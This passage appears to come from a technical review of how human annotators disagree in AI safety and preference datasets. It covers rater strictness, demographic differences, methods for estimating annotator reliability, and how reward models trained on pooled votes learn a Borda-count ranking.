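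When two people rate the same conversation, its harmfulness is the same for both, so in the model their ratings can differ only because of strictness and noise. On these figures, strictness accounts for about 42% of that variation. This is probably the best available estimate of how much disagreement in the DICES data is persistent, but it is likely too low. Some raters have stable habits that the model counts as noise, such as being lenient about most things but always flagging medical advice. Distinguishing these habits from inconsistency would require having the same person judge the same conversation more than once, or using a model that also accounts for topics.

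A strict rater does not necessarily have different values, either. With 16 or more questions and a rule that one "yes" is enough, someone who reads a single question broadly will call many conversations unsafe. But strict raters sometimes agreed with safety experts, whose verdicts Aroyo and colleagues also obtained for the smaller collection. In 30% of those conversations, the experts sided with the outvoted raters, judging the conversation unsafe when the crowd's majority had judged it safe.

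The 42% does not apply to preference comparisons, where a rater's strictness, like generosity, largely cancels out. In a comparison, the counterpart of strictness would be a lasting taste for something that distinguishes the two answers, such as brevity. Such tastes might be found among the causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identify, but the DICES figure does not measure how strong they are.

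### How far groups differ

If some raters are persistently stricter than others, the next question is whether they belong to recognizable groups. One DICES conversation shows how large a gap between groups can be. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would wait for the user to return. Homan and colleagues report that 36% of the 25 White raters called the exchange unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. With so few raters, the gap of 34 percentage points is very uncertain, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 7 to 61. Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration, so it is not typical.

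Three more datasets help show what is typical. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) compares groups in the smaller DICES collection and in D3, a set of social media comments that people around the world rated for offensiveness. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVE, in which people judged how harmful AI-generated images were. PluriHarms, the most recent, has a complete grid of harm ratings.

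| Dataset | Raters | Overlap between raters | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, smaller collection | 104 | All rated all 350 conversations | Gender, age, race |
| D3 | 4,309 in 21 countries | At least 3 raters per comment from each region | 8 world regions, gender, age |
| DIVE | 637 | 20–30 raters per image; about 50 images each | 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity |
| PluriHarms | 100 | All rated all 150 prompts | 10 demographic and 21 psychological measures |

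On average, most group differences are much smaller than the one over the lynching tree. In the version of Homan and colleagues' model that adds demographics without combining them, the odds ratio for Black raters compared with White raters is 1.14, where 1 would mean no difference. The 95% interval runs from 0.78 to 1.70, so the direction of the difference is uncertain. Two groups can therefore look similar when their ratings are averaged over more than a thousand conversations, even if they react very differently to one of them.

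South Asian raters do stand out in the same analysis, with a reported odds ratio of 3.1 (2.2 to 4.4) toward "unsafe". East Asian raters lean the other way, with an odds ratio of 0.53 (0.36 to 0.77). The model includes no term for the country where a rater lived, so some of the South Asian result may reflect a difference between raters in India and raters in the United States.

Estimates for narrower groups quickly become imprecise. Homan and colleagues estimated that Indigenous raters without a college education were about three times as likely as comparable White raters to call a conversation unsafe, but the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.7. The study had only ten Indigenous raters, so this estimate is based on a handful of people.

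A group might have the same average as everyone else and still hold a distinctive view, if its members flag different things. To detect this, Prabhakaran and colleagues (*GRASP*) divided the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with people outside it. A ratio above 1 means members agree with each other more than with outsiders. To judge whether a ratio could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters, keeping each person's votes together, and recalculated the ratio each time.

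In the smaller DICES collection, neither age nor gender alone produced a clear result. Latine raters had a ratio of 1.14. The nine white men had a ratio of 1.26, the only one that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. They called conversations safe almost three times as often as unsafe, compared with slightly less than twice as often for all raters. The nine Asian women had a ratio of 0.54. They agreed with each other only about half as well as they agreed with everyone else, so their demographic label does not correspond to a shared view.

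Even the cohesive groups disagreed a great deal internally. Agreement among White men was 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The ratio of 1.26 means only that this was somewhat higher than their agreement with others, which was 0.17.

D3 covers regional differences most broadly. PRISM is less suited to this, since no two of its participants rated the same item. In D3, the ratio was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, and all three remained significant after the correction. The ratio was 1.00 for the region around China and 1.04 for the region around India. Pooling raters from all the regions would therefore hide a shared view in some regions but little in others. Agreement within every region was again low, between 0.09 and 0.14.

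DIVE has enough people to measure average differences between large groups more precisely. Rastogi and colleagues recruited 23 to 25 raters for each combination of gender, age and ethnicity, and asked how harmful they personally found each image. A woman gave a higher score than a man with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest difference between ethnic groups was between Black and White raters, at 0.57, and the difference between the youngest and oldest age groups was 0.503. All of these were statistically significant (p < 0.01), but with 32,000 ratings even a very small difference can be. When the researchers asked how harmful other people would find the image, the probabilities for gender and ethnicity fell to 0.52 and 0.53, so raters from different groups apparently disagree less about what other people find harmful than about what they find harmful themselves.

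Small average gaps can still change the verdict on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated a typical safety test, in which a developer averages five raters' scores for an image and calls it unsafe if the average exceeds a threshold. They drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, and repeated this 100 times. Of the 450 images that involved bias or stereotypes, a panel of South Asian, Latine or Black raters typically flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other panel passed. For sexually explicit images, the choice of group usually mattered less.

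All the DIVE results come from images that the researchers selected because trained safety raters had disagreed about them. In an ordinary sample, the rates of disagreement would be lower and the gaps between groups would probably be smaller.

PluriHarms has the most detailed information about each person, but it may be the weakest evidence about groups. Li and colleagues condensed its 21 psychological measures into three factors and added ten demographic measures. These 13 traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings. Allowing the traits to interact raised this to 6.9%, while features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues argue that the 2.3% is low because of the dataset's design, since most of the variation lies between prompts.

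The small number of people is a more serious problem. Thirteen random numbers attached to each of 100 people would by chance explain, on average, 13/99, or about 13%, of the variance in people's average ratings. If that variance made up 28% of the total, as in DICES, the random numbers would account for 3.7% of the total, more than the real traits did. Ten of the 13 traits were statistically significant, but the trait model had no separate term for each annotator, so it treated 150 ratings from one person as 150 independent pieces of evidence about people with that person's education or politics. The apparent effects, such as lower harm ratings from more educated annotators, may be real, but 100 people are too few to establish them.

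### Do demographics predict how an individual votes?

A difference between group averages may be a poor guide to any one member. In the 2021 sentiment data, the gap between White and Black annotators' average agreement with the majority label (0.42 against 0.37) was only about a fifth of the standard deviation within each group. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen White annotator agrees with the majority more than a randomly chosen Black annotator does about 55% of the time. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The racial difference was reported at p = 0.03, but it is unclear why the published test implies about 2,390 observations when the dataset had 1,481 annotators.

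The gap is much larger in the lynching-tree conversation, but someone who guessed that every Black rater called it unsafe and no White rater did would still be wrong about 16 of the 48 raters.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, warn against treating group averages as individual views, which statisticians call the ecological fallacy. They also tested whether demographics help predict individual votes once a model can learn from each person's past votes. Their data were about 112,000 judgments of whether online comments were toxic, made by 5,002 annotators in the United States who labeled an average of 22 comments each.

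The researchers compared three models. The first had a component for each annotator, trained on that person's votes. The second also had components for demographic groups, so that people of the same gender, for example, shared one. The third was identical to the second, except that the researchers had shuffled the annotators among the groups. It served as a control, because extra components can improve predictions even if the groups are meaningless.

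Using the real groups did not improve predictions. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the three models scored 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6 at predicting men's votes, and 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 at predicting women's. Grouping people by age, education or sexual orientation made no significant difference either, and for most groups the shuffled version had the highest average score. Apparently, about 20 votes from a person already provided any useful information that their gender or age could have added.

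The experiment has limits, several of which Orlikowski and colleagues point out. They used a small language model and considered one demographic attribute at a time. In DIVE and DICES, some of the clearest patterns appeared only for combinations of attributes, such as young Black raters. The comments also covered toxicity in general, and demographics might matter more for comments that attack the annotator's own group, as the lynching-tree example suggests.

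Demographics could also be useful when a model has no other information about a person. Rastogi and colleagues had a small Gemma model from Google rate the DIVE images. Its ratings hardly correlated with those of the human raters (0.02 on average). When they prompted it to take the viewpoint of a person of a given gender, age and ethnicity, the correlation rose to 0.23.

The correlation rose to between 0.22 and 0.25 for every gender, age group and ethnicity, as one would expect if any persona at all made the model rate the images more like a human. Rastogi and colleagues did not include a condition with shuffled groups, in which the model adopts the wrong persona, so one can't tell how much of this large improvement came from using the right one.

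Homan and colleagues' results fit the view that demographics leave most individual differences unexplained. If demographics accounted for much of the variation in strictness, adding them to the model should reduce the remaining variation between raters. The standard deviation between raters was 0.85 without demographics, 0.90 with them, and 0.81 when race could interact with the other traits. The 95% intervals overlap substantially, so there is no clear change in either direction. The comparison is imperfect because the models with demographics probably had to leave out 44 raters who did not report their race. Homan and colleagues also report that demographics and the phase of data collection together explain 28% of the variance. This figure can't be attributed to demographics alone, because the phases used partly different conversations and the last phase contained more harmful ones.

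### Losing the labels and losing the link

The evidence above suggests that losing demographic labels is quite different from losing annotator IDs. Without demographic labels, nobody could have noticed that Black and White raters split over the lynching tree, or that a panel's ethnic makeup changes the verdict on some images. A developer also couldn't check whether its annotators resemble its users. IDs alone might reveal a cluster of people who flag the same images, but not that most of them are South Asian.

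Estimating how much individuals differ requires no demographic information, only a record of which votes came from the same person. That is enough to find the 450 sentiment annotators whom the majority label fits badly, to estimate the strictness of the DICES raters, or to detect any taste for short answers in MultiPref. These individual differences appear to be larger than the differences between demographic groups, and a developer who kept every rater's age, gender and race but discarded the IDs would miss most of them.

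That developer would also have trouble comparing groups. Group averages would still be available, but their uncertainty depends on how many people gave the ratings. Suppose that 25 people from one group each rate 350 conversations, and that stable differences between people account for only a tenth of the variance in ratings. The variance of the group's average is then about 36 times (1 + 349 × 0.1) what it would be if all 8,750 ratings were independent, so an analyst who treats them as independent will report a standard error about six times too small. The shuffling test in *GRASP* avoids this mistake by keeping each person's ratings together when it reassigns people to groups, which requires a dataset that shows which ratings each person gave.

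## How can a dissenting annotator be told from a careless one?

OpenAI and Anthropic used their records of which annotator made each choice mainly to find poor workers. But judging annotators by agreement screens out careful people with unusual views along with careless ones. *ARTICLE*, a paper on evaluating annotators' work in tasks such as labeling offensive speech, describes the two groups as hard to distinguish.

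### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979) addressed a version of this problem in medicine, where people make errors when they compile a patient's record and there is often no true answer to check them against. Their method, presented in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimates each person's error rates without needing a true answer. It became the standard starting point for judging annotators.

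Applied to preference comparisons, the method describes annotator *j* by a set of probabilities C_j(t, k), the chance that *j* votes k when the true answer is t. It begins with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority votes, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Assume the guesses are right and calculate each annotator's error rates. C_j(t, k) is the share of k votes among the pairs that *j* judged and whose true answer is t. A pair that is 80% likely to have the answer t counts as 0.8 of a pair.
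2. Assume the error rates are right and recalculate the answers. The probability that a pair's true answer is t is proportional to π_t · ∏ C_j(t, vote of j), where π_t is the share of all pairs with the answer t and the product runs over everyone who voted.

No round can make the observed votes less probable under the model, and the process stops when the numbers settle.

Suppose five annotators judge the same pairs, and A and B are equally likely to be right. In the first round, two annotators match the majority label 90% of the time and the other three match it 60% of the time. On one pair, the first two vote A and the other three vote B. Each vote from the first two multiplies the odds of A by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each vote from the other three multiplies the odds of B by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds of A are therefore 9²/1.5³, or 24 to 1, which gives A a 96% probability of being right even though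 it lost the vote. The next round counts this pair in favor of the first two annotators and against the other three, so the gap between their estimated error rates widens.

Without IDs, we have to treat every vote as 72% accurate, the group average. B's one-vote lead then gives it a 72% probability of being right.

Because the method allows only one true answer per pair, it can give a careless annotator's votes about the same weight as a dissenting annotator's. An annotator who reads one pair in five and guesses on the rest matches the true answer on 20% + 40% = 60% of the pairs. A careful, consistent annotator who prefers the other answer on 40% of the pairs also matches it on 60%.

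The method even reverses the votes of an annotator who dissents more often. If someone votes against the supposed truth 90% of the time, their vote for B multiplies the odds of B by 0.1/0.9, so it counts as evidence for A.

The pattern of "errors" could help distinguish a dissenting annotator from a careless one. A careless person's errors are scattered, while people who share a taste for long answers disagree with the majority on the same pairs. But the method can't use this pattern because, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, it assumes that annotators err independently of each other once the true answer is fixed.

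Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in another, labeling 500 items with five labels per item. Every annotator answered at random some of the time, and the two groups held opposite views on a certain share of the items. Dawid and Skene's method and three methods derived from it recovered the majority's views well. They recovered the minority's views less well as the groups disagreed on more items, which is unavoidable when a method produces only one answer per item.

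NUTMEG, an alternative method, infers a separate true answer for each group, so annotators lose credit only when they depart from their own group. Its estimates of how careful annotators were correlated at 0.81 with their true carefulness, compared with 0.58 for the closest older method. But it needs to know everyone's group in advance, and it assumes that all members of a group give the same answer whenever they are trying. The nine Asian women in DICES, for example, agreed with each other less than with everyone else, and NUTMEG would treat much of the disagreement among them as carelessness.

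The method also needs a lot of data on small groups. With five labels per item, it recovered 92% of a minority's views when the minority made up 30% of annotators. When the minority made up 10%, it did not reach that level even with 15 labels per item. On real data, it improved predictions of how polite people found a text, but not of how offensive they found it.

### Reliability weighting in preference training

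Huang and colleagues applied Dawid and Skene's method to language model training. They allowed three true answers (A, B or a tie) and scored each annotator's reliability as the average chance of a correct vote across the three. They discarded pairs whose most likely answer was a tie and trained on the rest, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. In the main version of their formula, a unanimous pair has a weight of about 0.88 and an evenly split pair has a weight of 0.5.

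They tried this with two small open models, three training methods (including DPO) and the two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Two benchmarks then used an AI judge to measure how often the trained models' answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model. The score rose in 32 of 36 comparisons. For example, the Llama model trained with DPO on MultiPref raised its win rate on one benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%.

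These gains don't show that it helps to know who cast each vote. MultiPref has real annotator IDs, but in HelpSteer2 the six list positions stood in for IDs. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that the contractor Scale AI supplied roughly 1,000 annotators, so each position may contain votes from hundreds of them. If real identities caused the improvement, it should be much larger on MultiPref. Yet on the benchmark that corrects for answer length, the average gain was 2.6 percentage points on MultiPref and 4.2 on HelpSteer2. Much of the HelpSteer2 gain comes from one training method that had worked very badly on that dataset, but the two datasets' gains were also similar with DPO alone.

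The first three positions in HelpSteer2 have higher average scores and less spread, and the next two show larger gaps between the two answers. These differences may come from the pairs rather than the people. Pairs have different numbers of votes, so the later positions are filled only for some pairs, and the positions will differ if those pairs are unusual.

The gains may come mostly from dropping contested pairs. Re-estimating the true answers raised the share of ties from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2, and the method removed all ties from the training data. In a test with DPO on MultiPref, the new labels alone produced about two thirds of the gain in the length-corrected win rate, while the weights alone produced almost none. Huang and colleagues found that dropping the pairs on which annotators had reported the least confidence helped less than their method.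 A sharper test would be to shuffle the real IDs among the votes and run the method again. HelpSteer2 comes close to providing that test, and the method still produced gains there.

The benchmarks also can't show whether the discarded votes were careless. Scores depend on which answers one AI judge prefers, so a model could score higher even if the discarded votes came from a sincere minority.

### Do all recorded preferences exist?

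Dawid and Skene's method can mistake a real preference for an error. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) worry about the opposite mistake, in which researchers treat a vote as evidence of a preference that doesn't exist. They draw on two ideas from research on surveys and decisions. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. A constructed preference is one that people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording can produce a different answer. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate".

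To look for such answers, they compared scores that the same person had given to identical or similar items in PRISM and PluriHarms, both of which use scales of about 100 points. They measured the similarity of prompts with a language model, on a scale where 1 means identical, and required at least 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms. Two scores counted as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more. The results depend heavily on which pairs of ratings go into the denominator:

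| Pairs of ratings by the same person | Counted as inconsistent |
|---|---|
| PRISM, main analysis | 136 of 683 (20%) |
| PRISM, all pairs with similar prompts | 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) |
| PluriHarms, all pairs with similar prompts | 240 of 673 (36%) |
| PluriHarms, "strongly inconsistent" pairs only | 78 of 673 (12%) |

The 55% for PRISM probably doesn't measure wavering. PRISM participants score several models' answers to the same opening message, so many of these pairs may involve different answers, which deserve different scores. The rate also stays between 54% and 55% whether the required similarity is 0.6 or 1. If it measured people's failure to repeat a judgment, it should fall as the items become more alike. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their similar pairs, and this figure seems to come from the same large pool.

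The 36% for PluriHarms has a related problem. It covers only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt is more harmful than the other by the researchers' own criteria. An annotator who scores the worse prompt at least 15 points higher has made a sensible distinction, but still counts as inconsistent. The researchers' breakdown suggests this accounts for over 100 of the 240 cases.

The three remaining pairs, each the same request in different words, are better evidence. Within these pairs, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

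Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs to the 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled view. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The researchers selected all 44 pairs because they were inconsistent, so the pairs can't show how often people contradict themselves. The labels are also interpretations. The researchers called an inconsistency a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk got that label. The person who greeted the chatbot may have had a reason for the low score, such as a better greeting from another model on the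 same screen.

### Consistent annotators and strict annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency changes what is judged harmful. They used a different measure of inconsistency, which doesn't involve repeated items. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme. They divided this by the variance of equally large random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

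The annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful, on average, than those above it. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments make the pooled ratings too permissive.

Another explanation is that the ratio partly measures strictness. Li and colleagues wrote the prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful. Suppose a theme has five prompts of increasing severity. A strict annotator might score them 85, 90, 95, 95 and 100, and a more lenient one 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Both put the prompts in a sensible order and might repeat every score exactly a month later. But the lenient annotator's scores vary more within the theme, which will usually produce a higher ratio. The 13-point difference may therefore reflect only a difference in leniency.

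In the most prominent result, removing "highly inconsistent" annotators, meaning the half above the median for inconsistency, flips the majority label, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. The underlying simulation repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and labeled the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 labels, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11.

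Seventeen of the 150 prompts is 11%, not 18.6%. The higher figure may come from adding the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%, or it may refer to a smaller set of prompts. Either way, labels flip more easily in PluriHarms than in most datasets because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, intending 64% to fall in the middle of the harm scale. On such prompts, even removing a random half of the annotators would change some labels.

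Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predict the ratio, so these traits are of little use for screening out inconsistent people in advance. None of the 14 traits they tested in PluriHarms was significant at the 5% level. Stable differences between annotators made up only about 11% of the variance that the traits left unexplained, while differences between themes made up about half. The same person can therefore look consistent on one theme and erratic on another, so the ratio is a weak reason to remove anyone from the whole dataset.

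### The challenge to pluralism

The argument behind these numbers is important despite their problems. Researchers who favor pluralism want models to represent different groups' preferences or adapt to each user, instead of following the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues object that this assumes annotators have preferences to represent. If the dissenting votes come from wavering annotators, a model that adapts to individuals would only learn their noise. They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, rewording questions that produce constructed preferences, and using pluralist methods only for votes that pass consistency tests.

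Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a richer statistical model, with separate parameters for each annotator, could absorb the noise. They answer that different failures need different remedies, since a better noise model can't recover a preference that was never there. They also point to the lean toward permissive ratings, but this point is weaker if the lean reflects how strict the annotators are. A second objection is that errors average out in large datasets, which is true only if the errors don't favor one side. A third is that people were not paying attention, but Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the inconsistencies persisted among people who had passed attention checks and varied with the wording and type of content.

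They concede that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be reasonable. They also acknowledge that we don't yet know how common non-attitudes are in the data that companies use, or whether removing them would produce better models.

Telling dissent from carelessness requires data that link each annotator's answers, so the challenge is not an argument for pooling. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because most preference datasets don't let anyone compare one person's answers to similar items. Without IDs, one person's three scores for "Hi there!" would look like disagreement among three people.

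### Combining consistency with agreement

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, propose checking both whether annotators agree with each other and whether they agree with themselves when they see an item again. They had 16 crowdworkers label 50 contested items for each of four language tasks, and label them again two weeks later. On average, two people agreed 67% of the time, and people agreed with their own earlier answers 74% of the time.

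When people marked texts as offensive or not, the figures were 68.3% and 74.4%. By the rule for repeated votes, this gap of about 6 percentage points means that stable differences between people explain roughly a fifth of the disagreement. The estimate is rough because it comes from 16 people and counts any real change of mind as wavering.

All 16 people had similar self-agreement, between 67.5% and 81.5%, although each had a perfect approval record on the hiring platform. A developer who removed everyone who contradicts themselves on a quarter of contested items would lose much of a good workforce. It makes more sense to compare annotators with others who repeated the same items:

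- If an annotator is consistent and usually agrees with others, use the votes as they are.
- If an annotator is consistent but often disagrees, keep the votes as dissent and look for others with the same pattern.
- If an annotator is inconsistent on items where others are consistent, suspect carelessness and review the work before removing it.
- If nearly everyone is inconsistent on an item, suspect the question or a near-tie between the answers, and don't blame the annotators.

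The rule needs enough repeated items, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 per annotator. Even with 20, an annotator whose true self-agreement is 75% could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95%, so only extreme cases will stand out.

Asking annotators to label the same items again is also much better at finding unstable votes than at explaining them. Abercrombie and colleagues asked two experts to judge whether each item was subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their judgments were not significantly related to agreement between annotators or to each annotator's consistency over time, and the experts often disagreed with each other.

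Some careless annotators are consistent. One who always clicks on the first answer will pass a retest, though switching the order of the answers would expose them. One who always picks the longer answer to avoid reading either will look like someone who values detail. Conversely, a careful person who finds two answers equally good may contradict themselves as often as someone who flips a coin. Including some pairs with an obviously better answer can help distinguish the two, because the careful person will get those right.

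Annotators who consistently read "helpful" differently are still the hardest case. In the example Ghafouri and colleagues give, the word can mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Votes alone won't show whether these annotators would agree if the instructions defined it. A developer could interview them, or clarify the instructions and ask the same people to vote again. If the disagreement then disappears, it came from the wording; otherwise, the annotators more likely want different things.

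## What does a reward model learn from pooled votes?

Even if screening leaves only careful annotators with stable preferences, a developer who pools their votes still has to combine many people's preferences into a single score for each answer. This requires weighing one person's preferences against another's. The mathematics of standard training determines that weighting, usually without the developer deliberately choosing it.

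### One formula for many people

Even if each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own scores, the pooled votes generally don't follow it with any single set of scores. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove this in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* with an example in which half of the people score three answers 1, 2 and 3, and the other half score them 1, 2 and 4.

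In the pooled votes, the middle answer beats the worst 73.1% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 1 point. The best answer beats the middle 80.6% of the time, a lead of 1.42 points. Leads add up under the formula, so the best answer should be 2.42 points ahead of the worst and win 91.9% of their comparisons. It actually wins 91.7%. The gap is tiny because the two halves barely disagree, but no three scores can reproduce all three percentages, so training can only fit them approximately. Such gaps can get larger when people disagree more.

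### The Borda count

The Bradley–Terry scores fit the votes best when the following holds for every answer *a*:

Σ D(b) · σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ D(b) · P(a preferred to b)

Both sums run over all answers *b*, and D(b) is the frequency of *b* as the alternative. The left side is the share of comparisons that the fitted scores predict *a* will win, and the right side is the share that *a* wins in the data. The fitted scores therefore match each answer's overall win rate, even if they mispredict individual match-ups.

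The right side is also the answer's Borda count, a term from voting theory. The left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count has a higher score. The reward model therefore ranks answers by how often they win.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on pooled votes learns the Borda ranking when all pairs are equally common. They credit Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results from 2014 that did not consider differences between annotators. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to DPO, where the log-ratio of probabilities replaces the score, and to alternatives that appear with unequal frequency. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, emphasize that even infinitely many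 votes lead to the Borda ranking instead of the ranking by average reward.

The theorem assumes that the model can assign any score to any answer, and that annotators have compared many answers to the same prompt. Most datasets have only one pair per prompt, so a real reward model has to generalize from similar prompts, and the Borda count is an idealized description of what it learns.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a vote but is not an input to the reward model. In pooled data, the annotator's identity is hidden context. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' votes. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which is slightly better for most users and much worse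 for the students who need the money.

Hidden context can also be the instruction an annotator was given. HH-RLHF, for example, mixes votes on helpfulness with votes on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data so that the prompt no longer revealed which instruction applied, then trained reward models on each kind of vote and on a mixture. They tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained on helpfulness votes preferred the harmful answer in 52.4% of the pairs, and the one trained on harmlessness votes did so in 3.7%. The model trained on the mixture did so in 25.1%, a compromise that neither group of votes expressed.

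### Direction without strength

An example from Shirali and colleagues shows how the Borda count can differ from the average reward. Three equally common types of people judge short, medium and long summaries. Type A loves long summaries, type B loves short ones, and type C slightly prefers medium ones.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A's reward | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B's reward | 4 | 1 | 0 |
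| Type C's reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Share of pooled comparisons won | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but win the most votes. Against short summaries, types A and C each prefer medium by 1 point and vote for it 73.1% of the time. Type B prefers short by 3 points and votes for medium 4.7% of the time. Averaged across the three types, medium gets 50.3% of the votes. It gets the same share against long summaries, with the roles of A and B swapped.

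Type B's preference is three times as strong as either of the others, but it doesn't have three times the effect on the votes. A 1-point preference moves a person's votes 23 percentage points away from an even split, and a 3-point preference moves them 45 percentage points. Two 1-point preferences therefore slightly outweigh one 3-point preference. Preferences stronger than 3 points have little additional effect, because nobody can vote for an answer more than 100% of the time. A vote records which answer someone prefers, and the strength of the preference shows only in how consistently they vote that way.

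These pooled votes happen to fit the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, with medium 0.013 points ahead of the other two. A developer who checked how well the reward model predicts the votes would find nothing wrong, although medium should be 0.33 points behind.

The pooled scores put medium summaries 0.013 points ahead, a lead so small that it would take about 100,000 votes per pair to detect reliably. It matters more that the pooled scores no longer show the 0.33-point deficit medium summaries have in average reward. Suppose a language model starts out writing all three lengths equally often, and the developer trains it with a penalty weight of β = 0.1. With the pooled scores, it ends up writing medium summaries 36% of the time. With the average rewards, it would do so less than 2% of the time.

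Strength of preference can disappear even more completely from pooled votes when a few people feel very strongly. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, everyone gives a bland answer a reward of 0.5. An edgy answer gets 1 from 90% of people and −10 from the other 10%, who find it offensive. The edgy answer has a lower average reward than the bland one (−0.1 versus 0.5), yet it wins 56% of the votes. It would still win 56% if the offended minority gave it −100.

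Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of ranks. If people always vote for the answer they prefer, an answer's Borda count is the share of alternatives each person ranks below it, averaged over people. Someone's favorite gets the same credit whether they find it barely better than their second choice or vastly better.

The average reward is also difficult to measure. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that votes can reveal only differences between scores. This alone doesn't affect how answers rank, because adding 5 to all of one person's scores raises every answer's average equally. But comparing how strongly different people feel requires a common scale, and the Bradley–Terry formula supplies one by assuming that people who vote more consistently care more. An annotator with strong views who votes inconsistently out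 of haste would appear to have weak preferences.

### The influence of the alternatives

An answer's Borda count depends on the answers it is compared with, so the ranking can change when the mix of alternatives changes, even if nobody's preferences do. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people. One type gives answers X, Y and Z rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The average rewards are 4.5, 5 and 4, so Y is best.

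In the pooled votes, Y beats X with 50.2%. But X wins 57.5% of the votes against Z, while Y wins only 52.0%. If Z rarely appears in the data, Y ranks first because it beats X directly. Once Z makes up about 4% of the sampled answers, X's better record against Z moves X into first place. A developer could cause this reversal just by generating answers with a slightly different model.

If everyone had the same Bradley–Terry scores, the mix of alternatives would not matter, because the better answer would have a higher win rate against any alternative. Here, no single set of scores fits all three percentages. The results of X against Y and of Y against Z imply that X should win only 51.8% of its comparisons with Z. The mix of alternatives determines how heavily training weights the error on each percentage.

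To see how often this might happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues analyzed 1,519 multiple-choice questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They grouped respondents by political leaning and estimated each group's reward for every option from how many members had chosen it. They then calculated whether any other mix of options would change the Borda ranking from an equal mix.

The ranking could change in 306 questions (20%), and the top option could change in 136 (9%). In half of the cases where a change was possible, shifting less than 23% of the sampling weight from some options to others was enough to cause it.

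One of the questions asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When the alternatives were equally common, "not too likely" ranked first by Borda count, although it was only the second or third choice of each political group. The average reward was highest for "not at all likely", the top choice among Republicans. Shifting 20% of the sampling weight was enough to change the Borda winner.

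The 306 questions are a rough upper limit, because the calculation allowed any mix in which every option still appeared occasionally, however lopsided, and counted a change of order even when the two options were almost tied. For the other 80% of questions, none of these mixes would have changed the ranking. Shirali and colleagues also report that the Borda count and the average reward agreed in most cases, probably because the political groups often gave similar answers.

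Treating each political group as if all its members had the same rewards hides any disagreement within the group. The survey also contains no pairwise votes, and an answer about one's next car is not quite a preference that a chatbot could satisfy. The analysis makes it plausible that the problem occurs outside invented examples, but does not show how common it is in AI preference data.

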